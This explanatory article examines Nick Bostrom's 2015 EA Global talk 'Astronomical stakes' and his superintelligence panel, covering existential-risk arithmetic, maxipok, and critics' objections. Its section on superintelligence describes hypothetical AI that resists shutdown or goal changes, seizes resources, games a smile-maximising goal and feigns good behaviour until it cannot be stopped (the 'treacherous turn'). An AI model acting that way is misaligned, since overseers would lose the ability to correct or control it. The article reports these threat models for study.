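# Nick Bostrom's EA Global 2015 talk on existential risk and superintelligence

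## What did Bostrom say at EA Global 2015, and where?

In the summer of 2015, the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a talk called "Astronomical stakes", about the long-term future of humanity, at Effective Altruism Global (EA Global), a conference series. At the same conference, he joined Elon Musk on a panel about machines far more capable than people, the subject of his 2014 bestseller *Superintelligence*. Records show that both took place at EA Global: San Francisco, held at Google's offices in Mountain View, California, and not in Oxford, where the talk is sometimes placed. Bostrom worked in Oxford, and EA Global also met there that summer.

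### The speaker, the movement and the conferences

Bostrom is Swedish-born and has a background in physics, computational neuroscience, logic, artificial intelligence and philosophy, according to his *Curriculum Vitae*. In 2005 he founded the Future of Humanity Institute, a research group at Oxford University that ran until April 2024. Anders Sandberg, who worked there for most of that time, wrote its history in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024). One of its core topics was existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of the permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. The second half of that definition includes futures where people survive but civilisation never recovers.

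Bostrom began a book on existential risk in 2009. According to Sandberg, the chapter on artificial intelligence outgrew its planned scope and became a separate research project, then the book *Superintelligence*. *Superintelligence* uses the term to mean an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. So by 2015 Bostrom could speak about both existential risk in general and the risk from machines in particular, and he had a slot for each on the conference programme in California.

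Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the most effective ways to help others. Before the California event, HuffPost UK's *Elon Musk To Address 'Nerd Altruists' At Google HQ* described the expected crowd as technologists, entrepreneurs, students and activists. Dylan Matthews, in Vox's *I spent a weekend at Google talking with nerds about charity* (2015), traced the movement to GiveWell, an organisation that evaluates charities, while Sandberg stresses the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill. An early paper by Ord found that the cost-effectiveness of health programmes in poor countries varied by many orders of magnitude, so a funder who failed to prioritise could easily lose 99% of the possible benefit. Results like this help explain why effective altruists work so hard on cause prioritisation, which is deciding which problems should get the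 next unit of money or work.

Effective altruists took up the topic of existential risk from Bostrom's group, and the group began to follow them in choosing research topics by where its work would make the most difference.

EA Global held three conferences in 2015. The California conference ran from 31 July to 2 August, according to Vox. Another was held in Melbourne. The last, in Oxford, ran from 28 to 30 August, according to Fistula Foundation's *CEO Kate Grant Speaks at Oxford University* (2015).

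### The keynote and the panel in California

The organisers posted the video on the movement's online forum as *Nick Bostrom: Astronomical stakes* (EA Global, 2015) and described it as an "EA Global: San Francisco 2015 talk". *Invited Keynote Speaker* (2015), a notice from Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute, lists a keynote and a place on a panel called "Superintelligence", both at EA Global in San Francisco in August 2015. Both events also appear in *EA Global Videos* (2015), an index of the conference's recordings compiled by Jeff Kaufman, who spoke there about global poverty.

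The organisers used "San Francisco" loosely for a campus in Silicon Valley, but there is little doubt about which conference they meant. They also used the label for the opening talk, in the forum post *Will MacAskill*, and Kaufman lists an opening by MacAskill in the same programme as Bostrom's keynote and Musk's panel. HuffPost UK had already announced that Musk would appear at the Googleplex.

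Kaufman's index shows that "Big Picture" was one of the conference's tracks, alongside "What to Do" and "The Future of EA", and not part of the talk's title, although the institute's notice gives the title as "Astronomical Stakes, Big Picture". Rob Wiblin of the Centre for Effective Altruism introduced the track. The exact day of the talk is less certain. The conference opened on July 31, so if the institute meant "August" strictly, Bostrom spoke on Saturday the 1st or Sunday the 2nd.

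The superintelligence panel had five people on stage. Daniel Dewey, a colleague of Bostrom's at the Future of Humanity Institute, moderated. The panellists were:

- Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley
- Elon Musk, of SpaceX and Tesla
- Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI safety
- Nick Bostrom

Matthews called this appearance the "most hyped event" of the conference, and *Has Effective Altruism Lost Its Focus on Real Problems?* (2015), in The Chronicle of Philanthropy, repeated the phrase. It is also the less well preserved of Bostrom's two appearances. The forum user Xerxes asked for the video in the September open thread and again in October. Kaufman marked the video "missing" in his index in November, and it is still marked that way in a version he last updated in August 2016.

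### Did Bostrom also speak in Oxford?

Much less survives about the Oxford programme. Tyler Alterman's *New EA Global* (2015), the organisers' July announcement on the forum, named two speakers, Dan Ariely and Jaan Tallinn. Giving What We Can's *EA Global Oxford* (2015), an attendee's account from September, covers an opening by Michelle Hutchinson, Ord on the cost-effectiveness of HIV and malaria programmes, a workshop with Jonathan Courtney, and Ariely on self-control. Neither piece mentions Bostrom.

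This is only weak evidence that he stayed away. Alterman was advertising a conference and picked two famous names. The attendee was writing a personal essay about doing good and left out Tallinn, one of the two advertised speakers. The attendee also left out Kate Grant, chief executive of the Fistula Foundation, although her organisation reports that she spoke, and could have left out Bostrom too. Bostrom lived nearby and could have joined a session at short notice.

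A full programme would probably settle the matter. Alterman linked to one on the conference's website, but no archived copy has been found. A list of Bostrom's lectures would also do, but his current *Curriculum Vitae* gives only a total of "over 300 keynotes, fireside chats, and panel discussions". No recording of him at the Oxford conference has been found either. "Astronomical stakes" was probably a California talk. Bostrom may also have spoken in Oxford, but no positive evidence of this has been found.

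How the Oxford placing arose is a matter for conjecture, and there are several candidates.

Perhaps the most likely explanation is a confusion with the year before. On 9 July 2014, Bostrom spoke at Good Done Right, a conference on effective altruism at All Souls College, Oxford. A notice from the Future of Humanity Institute, *Invited Keynote Speaker* (2015), also lists that talk as a keynote. Its subject was the "crucial consideration", an idea or argument that, if sound, would overturn one's view of which actions to pursue. Pablo Stafforini thought the talk so valuable that he transcribed it, and the text is available as Bostrom's *Crucial Considerations and Wise Philanthropy*, with audio and slides. This makes the 2014 talk much easier to find than a California talk from 2015.

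Some readers may also have placed the talk in Oxford because they mistook the date of the video post for the date of the talk. In an archive of the forum, EA Global (2015), the post with Bostrom's video is dated 28 August 2015, the day the Oxford conference opened. But the organisers posted many videos that day. Seventeen others have the same timestamp to the minute, and more followed in the afternoon, including talks from Melbourne.

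Even that date may not be genuine, because the organisers could have added the forum posts later and backdated them. The posts link to YouTube, but the videos were on Vimeo when Kaufman made his index on 16 November, and he recorded switching most of his links to YouTube only in May 2016. However, the videos could have been on both sites all along.

Niel Bowerman, then assistant director of Bostrom's institute, gave a talk with the same title, "Astronomical stakes", at the Melbourne conference. The organisers' post, *Niel Bowerman*, describes it as a discussion of two possible existential risks, pandemics and superintelligence. Someone who remembers a 2015 talk from Bostrom's institute about existential risk and superintelligence might be thinking of Bowerman's.

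Bostrom gave public talks in Oxford in this period. In February, the university's podcast site added a 72-minute recording of a book talk, Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2015). On 29 October he gave a live-streamed lecture, announced in the Oxford Martin School's *Facing the unknown* (2015). Both were events of the Oxford Martin School, an interdisciplinary research school at the university, and neither was connected to EA Global.

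### What the sources can support

The keynote survives as a video and audio recording, which is the authority on what Bostrom said. No transcript has been published. The organisers wrote that they had not made one and invited volunteers to do it. No captions or attendees' notes have surfaced. The written sources on the talk's content give little detail and vary considerably in quality.

The best of them is the organisers' single sentence, in which EA Global reports that Bostrom talks about "the opportunity costs of delayed technological development". However, this wording is nearly identical to the subtitle of Bostrom's 2003 paper, "Astronomical Waste: The Opportunity Cost of Delayed Technological Development". Whoever wrote the sentence may have summarised the video, or may have recognised the theme and borrowed the wording. Either way, it links the talk to the paper, but it doesn't show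 how closely Bostrom followed the paper in 2015 or what he added.

Press coverage is of limited use for the keynote. Matthews was at the conference, since Kaufman lists him on a panel about the media, but the Chronicle of Philanthropy's summary of his report mentions Bostrom only as a member of the superintelligence panel. The report's best-known passage about Bostrom gives numbers, including an estimate that the future could hold 10^54 human life-years. Slate Star Codex's *Stop Adding Zeroes* (2015), a blogger's reply, quotes that passage, in which Matthews introduces Bostrom's words with "Bostrom writes". The figures therefore come from print and should not be treated as something the audience heard, although Bostrom may well have used similar ones in the talk.

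A later talk by Wiblin, *Making sense of long-term indirect effects*, provides useful evidence of another kind. In it he presents "the astronomical stakes idea" and credits Bostrom with both the idea and the name. He presumably knew Bostrom's keynote, since he had introduced the track it was in, but he was using the idea for his own purposes and not reporting on a particular occasion.

The most detailed source, and the least reliable, is the entry for Bostrom's *Astronomical stakes* (2015) in Stafforini's online bibliography. It includes a one-paragraph summary labelled "AI-generated abstract", with no indication of what text the software worked from, and parts of the summary look wrong. It defines the cosmic endowment as a measure of the happiness that the universe could contain, whereas the term normally refers to the matter and energy that a civilisation starting from Earth could in principle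 reach and use. According to the abstract, Bostrom also suggested that handing out bed nets could be "highly effective at reducing existential risk", which would be a surprising claim for him to make outright. He might have raised it as an objection, or as an example of how hard indirect effects are to trace, and the software might have left out that context. The entry's date, 25 November 2015, can't be the date of the talk, though it would fit an upload to YouTube shortly after Kaufman made his index. The abstract is a lead to check against the recording and shouldn't be quoted as evidence of Bostrom's views.

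Subject to those cautions, the talk was about what humanity loses when technological development is delayed. The title and the organisers' description connect it with Bostrom's argument about astronomical waste, the value lost for each unit of time in which the cosmic endowment goes unused. In print, he concludes from that argument that survival matters more than speed. If the abstract is right, he likewise told the audience that reducing existential risk should be the overriding priority for effective altruists. The rest of this outline depends on the abstract alone. He answered objections from infinite ethics, which asks how to compare outcomes if the universe already contains infinite value, and from the possibility that we live in a computer simulation. Both are plausible topics, as he had published on each. He then turned to practice, with bed nets as an example, and closed by calling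 for several approaches at once, including work on AI safety and on macrostrategy, the study of how present choices affect humanity's long-run prospects. If this outline is right, AI came up near the end as one item among several, and the longer discussion of superintelligence took place on the panel.

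## Why did he tell effective altruists to put existential risk first?

Bostrom argues in his published work that nearly all the people who could ever live would live in the future, and that they will never exist if humanity destroys itself first. Slightly improving the odds of survival therefore does more good, on average, than almost anything else a donor could pay for. The EA Forum's reference entry *Astronomical waste* helps to explain the title of the 2015 talk. It uses "astronomical waste" for the value lost by expanding into space late, and suggests "astronomical stakes" for the value lost by never expanding at all. Bostrom's argument moves from the first kind of loss to the second.

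### From the cost of delay to the cost of failure

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimates how many lives an advanced civilisation could support with the energy of stars that now goes unused. He counts only the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, which has roughly 10^13 stars. With technology that engineers have at least outlined, each star could power 10^42 computer operations per second. A human brain performs about 10^17 or fewer, so each star could support 10^25 simulated minds, and the supercluster 10^38. If a life lasts a century, each century of delay means 10^38 fewer lives, or about 10^29 fewer for each second.

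Bostrom gives a lower figure for readers who doubt that a computer could host a person. If an average star could support 10^10 biological humans, the supercluster could hold 10^23 of them, and each second of delay would still mean the loss of more than ten trillion potential lives.

Bostrom argues that, for a utilitarian (someone who judges actions by the total wellbeing they produce), whether we colonise space matters far more than when. Galaxies last for billions of years, while our choices could realistically shift the date of colonisation by years or decades. If colonisation were certain to happen eventually, a utilitarian might conclude that speeding up technology is the best thing to do, because bringing colonisation forward by even one second would do more good than any charity.

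Suppose the colonised future would last a billion years, with every year worth the same. Raising the chance of reaching it from 99% to 100% adds an expected ten million years of civilisation, so it would be worth accepting a delay of up to ten million years to gain that percentage point. If the chance of survival starts lower, the acceptable delay is longer, because a delay matters only if humanity survives. Bostrom's own figure is "over 10 million years", and he concludes that reducing existential risk should be utilitarians' "priority number one, two, three and four".

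People who aren't strict utilitarians can accept much of this. They can value friendship or noble character as well as happiness. They need only agree that a substantial part of what is good adds up across people, and that a life doesn't lose most of its value because it comes later.

Ten years after that paper, Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* estimated the total size of the future. The cosmic endowment is finite, because the accelerating expansion of the universe puts everything beyond a certain distance out of reach.

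| What the estimate counts | Main assumptions | Size |
|---|---|---|
| People on Earth | A billion people at a time, for a billion years | 10^16 lives |
| Biological humans in the reachable universe | One star in 1,000 has a planet that supports a billion people for a billion years | 10^34 years of life |
| Simulated minds in the reachable universe | The computing figures from 2003, with stars that last 5 billion years | 10^54 years of life, or 10^52 lives |

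Even the smallest estimate, 10^16 lives, is enough for his argument. Cutting existential risk by one millionth of one percentage point, or 10^-8, would have an expected value of 10^8 lives, which is a hundred million.

Bostrom repeats the calculation with 10^52 lives, giving that estimate only a 1% chance of being correct. He values cutting the risk by one billionth of one billionth of a percentage point at 10^20 lives, but his inputs give 10^30. Because the error understates the value by a factor of ten billion, it doesn't weaken his argument or change his conclusion, but it does show how hard it is to notice mistakes in numbers this large.

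Bostrom uses these estimates to derive maxipok, the rule that one should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. A future in which unconscious machines replace us would count as such a catastrophe, however rich and capable the machines were. Bostrom calls maxipok a rule of thumb. In his 2014 Oxford talk, he gave the exception that it could be right to accept slightly more existential risk to avoid a hellish future worse than extinction.

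### Crucial considerations

Someone who accepts maxipok still has to work out which actions lower the risk, and the Oxford talk was mostly about how hard that is. Bostrom described a hiker who carefully calculates how much water to carry and which bearing to take, then notices that the magnet in the compass has come loose, which makes all that fine-tuning worthless. A crucial consideration makes the fine-tuning of a plan for doing good worthless in the same way.

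Several of them in a row, pulling in opposite directions, make what Bostrom calls a deliberation ladder. His main example was whether to fund nanotechnology:

- Fund it, because it could bring better medicine and clean energy.
- Don't, because it could also bring new weapons of mass destruction.
- Fund it, because less responsible people will otherwise build it first.
- Don't, because the responsible people are already ahead, and more money would leave less time to prepare.
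- Fund it, because nobody will prepare seriously until a big project is under way, and a project that starts early will take longer.
- Don't, because superintelligence might come first and remove the danger.

He then added that openly opposing the funding might alienate scientists whose help one needs, and he saw no reason to think this was the last consideration.

Bostrom thought utilitarians were especially prone to this problem. Billions of people have tried to live a good ordinary life, and others can learn from their mistakes, but nobody has experience of steering a civilisation over billions of years.

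Bostrom suggested borrowing a method from chess. Players can't calculate every line to checkmate, so they judge positions by rough signs such as material and king safety. An altruist could likewise look for "signposts", easily recognised things that we have good reason to want more of or less of. His slides list some tentative answers. He wanted more international peace, more progress on controlling AI and a larger effective altruism movement, but slower progress in computer hardware, nanotechnology and AI itself, and he put a question mark next to economic growth.

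This uncertainty matters for the sums above because a donor may not know whether a grant will reduce the risk or increase it. If cutting the risk by 10^-8 is worth a hundred million lives, raising it by the same amount does equal harm. In the talk, Bostrom imagined an administrator in Oxford's computer science department who sets up a useful mailing list. The list slightly speeds up AI research, and so may make the world worse in expectation.

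He offered partial remedies, advising people to avoid hasty, irreversible action and to do more analysis. He also thought they should change their minds less than a striking new argument seems to warrant. To deal with uncertainty about which moral theory is right, he suggested imagining a parliament where each theory has delegates in proportion to its probability, and the delegates bargain over what to do.

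### Infinite ethics, simulations and bed nets

Bostrom raised all three topics in his 2015 talk, if its machine-generated abstract is accurate. His other work shows what he could have meant by each.

Infinite ethics threatens the arithmetic. As Bostrom explains on his website, the universe may be infinite and contain infinitely many happy and unhappy people. If so, the totals of good and bad are already infinite, and adding any finite amount, even 10^16 saved lives, leaves them unchanged. Bostrom examined many possible solutions and found that all had serious drawbacks. However, the same problem applies equally to adding up the benefits of malaria prevention, so it gives no reason to prefer ordinary charity to work on existential risk.

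The simulation argument concludes that at least one of three things is true: humanity will very probably die out before it becomes technologically mature, mature civilisations almost never run simulations of their ancestors, or we are almost certainly living in a simulation. So anyone who expects our descendants to survive and run many such simulations should think we are probably in one already, in which case there may be no real galaxies for us to colonise. One reply is that the stakes would still be large. Even a 1% chance that our world is the original would leave 10^14 of the 10^16 lives in expectation.

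Bed nets directly benefit people by protecting them from malaria. But Bostrom argued in 2013 that even saving a billion lives would almost certainly matter more through its effect on existential risk, for better or worse, than through the lives themselves. He had hinted at the direction of such effects in *Infinite Ethics* (2011), where he thought ending world hunger was more likely to raise humanity's chances of surviving and using its powers well than to lower them. The abstract's odd claim about bed nets may be an exaggerated version of this idea.

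Wiblin was more doubtful in his 2016 talk. He argued that health, wealth and education help people deal with natural threats, but that most of the danger comes from people. Prosperity makes them better at creating problems as well as solving them. Soviet industrialisation moved millions out of unproductive farm work, but it also helped Stalin get nuclear weapons soon after the United States. Wiblin still thought reducing poverty was probably good for the long run, though less so than it first appears.

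### Tiny probabilities of vast value

*Pascal's Mugging*, a short paper Bostrom published in the journal *Analysis* in 2009, describes one of the best-known problems for his own style of reasoning. A mugger with no weapon asks for your wallet and promises an enormous reward tomorrow. You don't believe the promise, but however small a probability you give it, the mugger can name a reward so large that handing over the wallet has the higher expected value. If that is a bad reason to hand over a wallet, multiplying 10^-8 by 10^16 may also be a bad reason to donate. Bostrom concedes in a note to the 2013 paper that extremely small chances raise important unresolved issues.

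His best reply is that the risk isn't tiny. He reports that people who have studied the question typically put total existential risk this century at 10–20%, though he admits these are subjective judgements. Cutting extinction risk by one percentage point would save an expected 60 million of the six billion people alive in 2003, not counting future generations. A cut of 10^-8 would save only 60 of them, and the rest of the hundred million lives come from the distant future. So the objection is weak against a large effort by society but much stronger against a single donor's small contribution.

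One step in Bostrom's argument is that a one-in-several-million chance of deciding an election can justify voting, because the result affects millions of people. Small contributions to reducing existential risk can be justified in a similar way, but the comparison is limited. We understand how votes decide elections, but nobody has a comparable model of how a research grant changes the chance of extinction.

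Some philosophers accept the mugger's logic, a position known as fanaticism. They argue that if you would always accept a slightly lower probability in exchange for a much larger prize, enough of these trades would leave you with a tiny chance of a vast good in place of a certain smaller one. To avoid this, you have to refuse one of the trades and hold that no prize, however large, could make up for a very slight drop in probability. It is hard to say why you should refuse at one step and not the next.

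*Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a paper published by the research organisation Forethought, discusses another response, which is to deny that value can grow without limit. If total value has a ceiling, the mugger cannot keep raising the value of what he promises. But the same ceiling may make 10^52 lives little better than a much smaller flourishing civilisation, so anyone who answers the mugger this way may also have to give up the larger of Bostrom's estimates.

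### How long would the future last?

The philosopher David Thorstad argues that calculations like Bostrom's overstate the value of reducing risk, partly because they ignore later dangers. To reach 10^16 lives, humanity has to survive ten million centuries in a row, not just this one.

If every century carried a 20% risk of extinction, the top of Bostrom's range, and that risk never fell, surviving the present century would gain that century and, on average, four more. With a billion lives per century, cutting this century's risk by 10^-8 would be worth 50 lives in expectation, compared with a hundred million in the original calculation. Cutting it by a whole percentage point would be worth about five years of civilisation instead of ten million, so a delay of a decade could lose more than it gained. Reducing risk now is therefore worth less if the permanent level of risk is higher.

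Bostrom would reply that the danger is temporary. In the 2014 talk he described the human condition as unstable over long periods, because either we die out or we reach technological maturity and spread through space. In the 2013 paper he expected the risk to be much lower once we reached that stage, because no disaster on a single planet could then kill everyone, few dangerous technologies would remain undiscovered, and superintelligent advisers could help foresee trouble.

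If there is even a 1% chance that he is right and that humanity would then last the full billion years, cutting the risk by 10^-8 is still worth about a million lives. The disagreement therefore depends on whether such a safe period is possible and how likely we are to reach it. There is very little evidence on either point. Thorstad also objects that future populations may be far smaller than the available resources would allow, which would especially shrink the estimates based on space colonisation.

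### Is survival the only thing to improve?

Some critics agree that the far future matters most but still reject maxipok. *Beyond Existential Risk* gives the example of a world government that would remove a 1% risk of extinction from bioterrorism, but would also lock in more authoritarian rule and make the whole future 5% less valuable. If a free future is worth 100, the expected value is 99 without the government and 95 with it, but someone who followed maxipok would still choose the government.

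Bostrom has a partial defence. He has written that the concept of existential risk is most useful when likely futures divide sharply into very good and very bad ones, and has suggested that many sufficiently good civilisations would move towards the best possible course. If so, improving a good future would add little. *Beyond Existential Risk* replies that an immortal dictator could settle on almost any kind of society and might choose never to find out what is morally best. This is a strong objection to maxipok as a strict rule, but a weaker one to the rule of thumb that Bostrom actually proposed. It still shows that someone who cares about the far future could reasonably work on political institutions as well as survival.

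### If only existing people count

On "person-affecting" views, morality is about making things better for people who exist or will exist anyway, so it is no loss if other possible people are never born. Bostrom considered such views in 2003. On these views, extinction would be bad because it would take about 40 years of life from each of six billion people. That would be a terrible disaster, but one broadly comparable to poverty, hunger and disease, so a donor could reasonably work on any of these problems.

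He added that if there is at least a 1% chance that some people alive today will live long enough to enjoy the benefits of advanced technology, they have an enormous amount to gain from it. But it has to arrive before they die, so unlike a utilitarian who counts everyone who might ever live, they have to weigh the risk of catastrophe against the risk of dying of old age first.

Bostrom put numbers on that trade-off in a working paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He assumes that people have an average of 40 years left, and that superintelligence could keep everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, which would give them about 1,400 years. If launching it immediately has a probability x of killing everyone, life expectancy still rises as long as (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any x below about 97%. If the technology added only 20 years,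 the limit would fall to 33%.

Waiting can make the launch of superintelligence safer, but people die in the meantime. In the paper's basic model, the best delay is usually less than ten years, unless the initial risk is very high and safety research is slow. For many settings, Bostrom favours developing the capability quickly and then pausing briefly before full deployment.

The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, called *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* "a bit of a shock" from someone known for wanting to prevent existential risk, although he had noticed hints of it in an October 2025 interview. He objects that most people would refuse such a gamble, that many care about generations not yet born, and that Bostrom never mentions asking for anyone's consent. These are serious objections to using the paper's model to guide policy. But the paper is less of a reversal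 than it looks, because Bostrom had already written in 2003 that a moral view that counts only people alive now should lead people to emphasise speed. In the paper's forum version, he says he left the analysis that counts future generations for later work, which "might never get done".

Whether a ten-year pause is worthwhile depends heavily on whose lives count. If the future lasts a billion years and everyone who might live in it counts, ten years is one part in a hundred million. The pause would make up for the delay if it lowered existential risk by roughly one millionth of a percentage point. If only existing people count, the pause is much harder to justify. Bostrom puts current deaths at 170,000 a day, so about 620 million people would die during those ten years, including some whom a successful superintelligence might have saved.

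## Why did superintelligence stand out among the risks?

Maxipok leaves open which existential risk to work on. Bostrom thought several technologies were dangerous, but his most prominent arguments in 2014 and 2015 were about AI. He thought superintelligence could be the best or the worst thing ever to happen to humanity. He also thought that research on controlling it was an unusually clear case where extra effort would lower the risk.

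He may have told the keynote audience much the same. Earthbound Report's *Where is effective altruism going?* (2015), a critical post by a blogger catching up on the conference sessions, describes the talk's argument and gives a figure of 10^58 possible happy lives. According to the post, Bostrom concentrated on AI and left out pandemics and climate change. AI is much less prominent in the machine-generated abstract. The blogger is the more reliable source, since he complained that other critics were quoting Vox instead of the speakers. But he discusses the keynote and the panel together and may have mixed them up.

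### From intelligence to power

Bostrom's TED talk, *What happens when our computers get smarter than we are?* (2015), begins by comparing Kanzi, an ape who learned 200 symbols for words, with the physicist Edward Witten. Their brains are much alike, because only about 250,000 generations separate humans and chimpanzees from their common ancestor, too few for complicated new mechanisms to evolve. So fairly minor changes in the brain took us from using broken branches to building intercontinental missiles. A chimpanzee is about twice as strong as a fit man of the same weight, yet the future of chimpanzees depends more on us than on them. Our future could depend on a superintelligence in the same way.

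Bostrom saw no reason for machine intelligence to stop at the human level. A neuron fires perhaps 200 times a second, while a transistor switches billions of times. Signals travel along nerves at up to 100 metres a second, but can travel through a computer at the speed of light. A brain also has to fit inside a skull, while a computer can fill a warehouse.

How quickly a machine might pass us is a separate matter. Bostrom's word for the climb from human level to superintelligence is "takeoff". Bostrom, in *The Road Ahead*, his slides for a January 2015 conference on AI safety, called a takeoff fast if it lasted minutes, hours or days, intermediate if it lasted months or years, and slow if it lasted decades or centuries. *Superintelligence* gives a simple formula for the speed:

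rate of improvement = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort going into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. At first, people supply the effort. After what Bostrom calls the crossover, the system supplies most of it, so each improvement adds to the effort behind the next one. If effort grows in proportion to intelligence and recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance also rises in proportion to intelligence, the two cancel out and growth is only linear. The formula therefore can't show that takeoff will be fast. In his slides, Bostrom says only that it "might be rather fast". A fast takeoff would leave people little time to correct mistakes and could let one project get far ahead of everyone else.

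### Why a capable machine might be dangerous

Bostrom treats intelligence as skill at steering the world towards a goal. In *Superintelligence* he argues that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal, a claim he calls the orthogonality thesis. So a very intelligent machine wouldn't necessarily come to care about people or anything else we value.

Most final goals would give a machine some of the same subgoals, such as surviving and gaining power, even if nobody programmed those in. Bostrom imagines an AI whose only aim is to settle the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers. It can't finish if someone switches it off or gives it a different aim, so it has a reason to prevent both. More computing power would help, so it also has a reason to take over resources, perhaps eventually the whole planet.

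The remaining difficulty is choosing a safe goal. Suppose programmers tell an AI to make people smile. While it is weak, it tells jokes and does useful things, and the programmers are pleased. Once it is superintelligent, it takes control and fixes everyone's face in a permanent grin, because that method is more reliable. *Superintelligence* describes how attempts to repair this instruction could fail. If the programmers forbid interference with facial muscles, the AI can stimulate the part of the brain that controls them. If they ask for happiness instead of smiles, it can put electrodes into the brain's pleasure centres.

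The example also shows why testing may not help. The AI's early behaviour was what the programmers wanted, and it would have been equally good if the goal had been safe. A machine that understood its situation might even behave well on purpose until nobody could stop it, which Bostrom calls the "treacherous turn".

Bostrom didn't think programmers could make a superintelligence safe by listing everything people care about. In the TED talk he proposed an AI that would use its intelligence to learn what we value and be motivated to act on what it learned. He was "fairly optimistic" that this was possible. He worried that somebody might solve the hard problem of making a superintelligence without solving the additional problem of making it safe.

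### When did experts expect it?

Bostrom's slides gave the results of a survey he had run with the philosopher Vincent Müller, published as *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016). The two invited 549 people to answer in 2012 and 2013. Müller and Bostrom asked by what year there would be a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of a machine that could "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human", assuming science continued without major disruption. They also asked how likely such machines were to lead to an existential catastrophe.

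| Group | Replies | 10% chance (median) | 50% chance (median) | 90% chance (median) | Existential catastrophe (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 | 18% |
| Conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 of 111 | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 | 24% |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of 250 | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 | 6% |
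| 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 | 8% |
| All | 170 of 549 | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 | 18% |

People from the conferences on artificial general intelligence, many of whom were working towards it, supplied 42% of the replies in the combined figures. They gave the earliest date for a 50% chance and the highest probability of catastrophe. The averages also leave out anyone who answered "never", as 28 people did for the 90% question. Counting those answers as later than any date would make the 2075 estimate later.

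Sceptics may have been less willing to answer Müller and Bostrom's questionnaire. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus refused, calling it biased and a waste of time. Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 people who hadn't answered and got three more replies. Those replies gave no sign that sceptics were missing, but three are too few to rule it out. Müller and Bostrom said they wanted to gauge opinion, not to produce well-founded predictions.

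The survey also gave limited support to the idea of a fast takeoff. The median respondent saw a 10% chance of superintelligence within two years of human-level machines, and 75% within 30 years. Among the most-cited authors, the figures were 5% and 50%.

Some prominent forecasts have been much earlier. Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in October 2023 that there was a 50% chance of artificial general intelligence by 2028, twelve years before the survey's combined median. He had held to that date for more than a decade. Legg attended the 2015 conference where Bostrom showed his slides, according to the Future of Life Institute, which organised it.

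Legg's forecast isn't directly comparable with the survey. He is one person who has spent his career building this technology, and his definition differs from Müller and Bostrom's, since a system could match typical human thinking before it could do most jobs. Still, anyone planning around the 2040 date from Bostrom's slides would have good reason to prepare for an earlier one.

In *A Difficult Topic*, Bostrom (2015) recommended a broad probability distribution over when superintelligence might arrive, because so little was known about how far away it was.

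### What did he want people to do?

On 4 May 2015 Bostrom spoke to Nick Beckstead of the Open Philanthropy Project, a grantmaking group that grew out of GiveWell. According to Open Philanthropy's notes, *A conversation with Dr. Nick Bostrom* (2015), he thought the field of AI safety was too young for anyone to know which approach was best, so individual researchers should follow the one they believed in and the field as a whole should try many. His examples included inverse reinforcement learning, which means working out someone's goals from their behaviour, and studying what current algorithms would do with unlimited computing power.

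He advised funders to look for capable people more than for promising projects. A funder might support someone for two years without prescribing the work, then judge the results. He also favoured research on strange problems that would arise only with human-level or superintelligent machines. Other funders would probably pay for research with near-term uses, so a far-sighted donor could make more difference elsewhere.

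Beckstead's notes also cover whether bringing talented people into AI does harm. Bostrom answered that adding 100 people to AI safety and 100 to AI development would substantially reduce existential risk overall, even if faster AI development was bad in itself. If, hypothetically, 50 people worked on safety and 10,000 on development, the newcomers would triple the first group and enlarge the second by 1%. This is a good argument, but it gets weaker as the safety field grows or if safety research speeds up development a lot.

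Other dangerous technologies offered fewer opportunities to speed up work that would clearly help. Bostrom thought faster progress in nanotechnology would probably increase existential risk, and that work enabling biological weapons very likely would. Even funding a safe area of bioengineering could backfire if other funders then moved their money into a riskier area nearby. Within AI, he thought faster progress would most clearly help in safety work. That gave donors worried about crucial considerations a strong reason to choose it, regardless of how likely an AI catastrophe was.

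In his slides, he also said he wanted AI developers and safety researchers to trust one another, and wanted there to be safety experts whom serious AI projects could and would want to hire. He also proposed a "Common Good Principle", under which people would develop superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity and in the service of widely shared ethical ideals.

### What did he say on the panel?

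Very little of the panel discussion survives. Dewey announced the panel on the EA Forum in *Effective Altruism Global SF panel on AI question* (2015) and invited questions. The panel was to meet on 1 August to discuss how effective altruism, astronomical stakes and AI relate to each other. Forum users asked whether AI safety was shorter of money or of researchers, whether governments should start coordinating, and whether humanity was more likely to die out with advanced AI or without it. Dewey hadn't promised to use any particular question, and no record shows which ones he chose.

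*AI and Effective Altruism* (2015), a post from MIRI, Soares's institute, records one remark by Bostrom because it was misunderstood. Choosing between "low", "medium" and "high", he said that people had a "low" probability of making a difference to AI risk. Matthews and others apparently took him to mean that AI was a long shot as a cause. Bostrom later told the post's author that he had meant the chance that any one person in the audience would "save the world from an AI catastrophe", not the chance of the catastrophe. He compared working on AI risk to volunteering for a presidential campaign.

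The explanation is consistent with what he had written about voting, and it answers the charge that he was asking people to worry about a tiny risk. It doesn't show how large he thought the risk was. MIRI called the risk "high-probability if we do nothing" and said it would work on something else if it thought the danger very unlikely. Bostrom was more tentative that year, writing in *A Difficult Topic* that the control problem looked harder than people might have supposed but could still have an easy solution.

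### Objections in 2015

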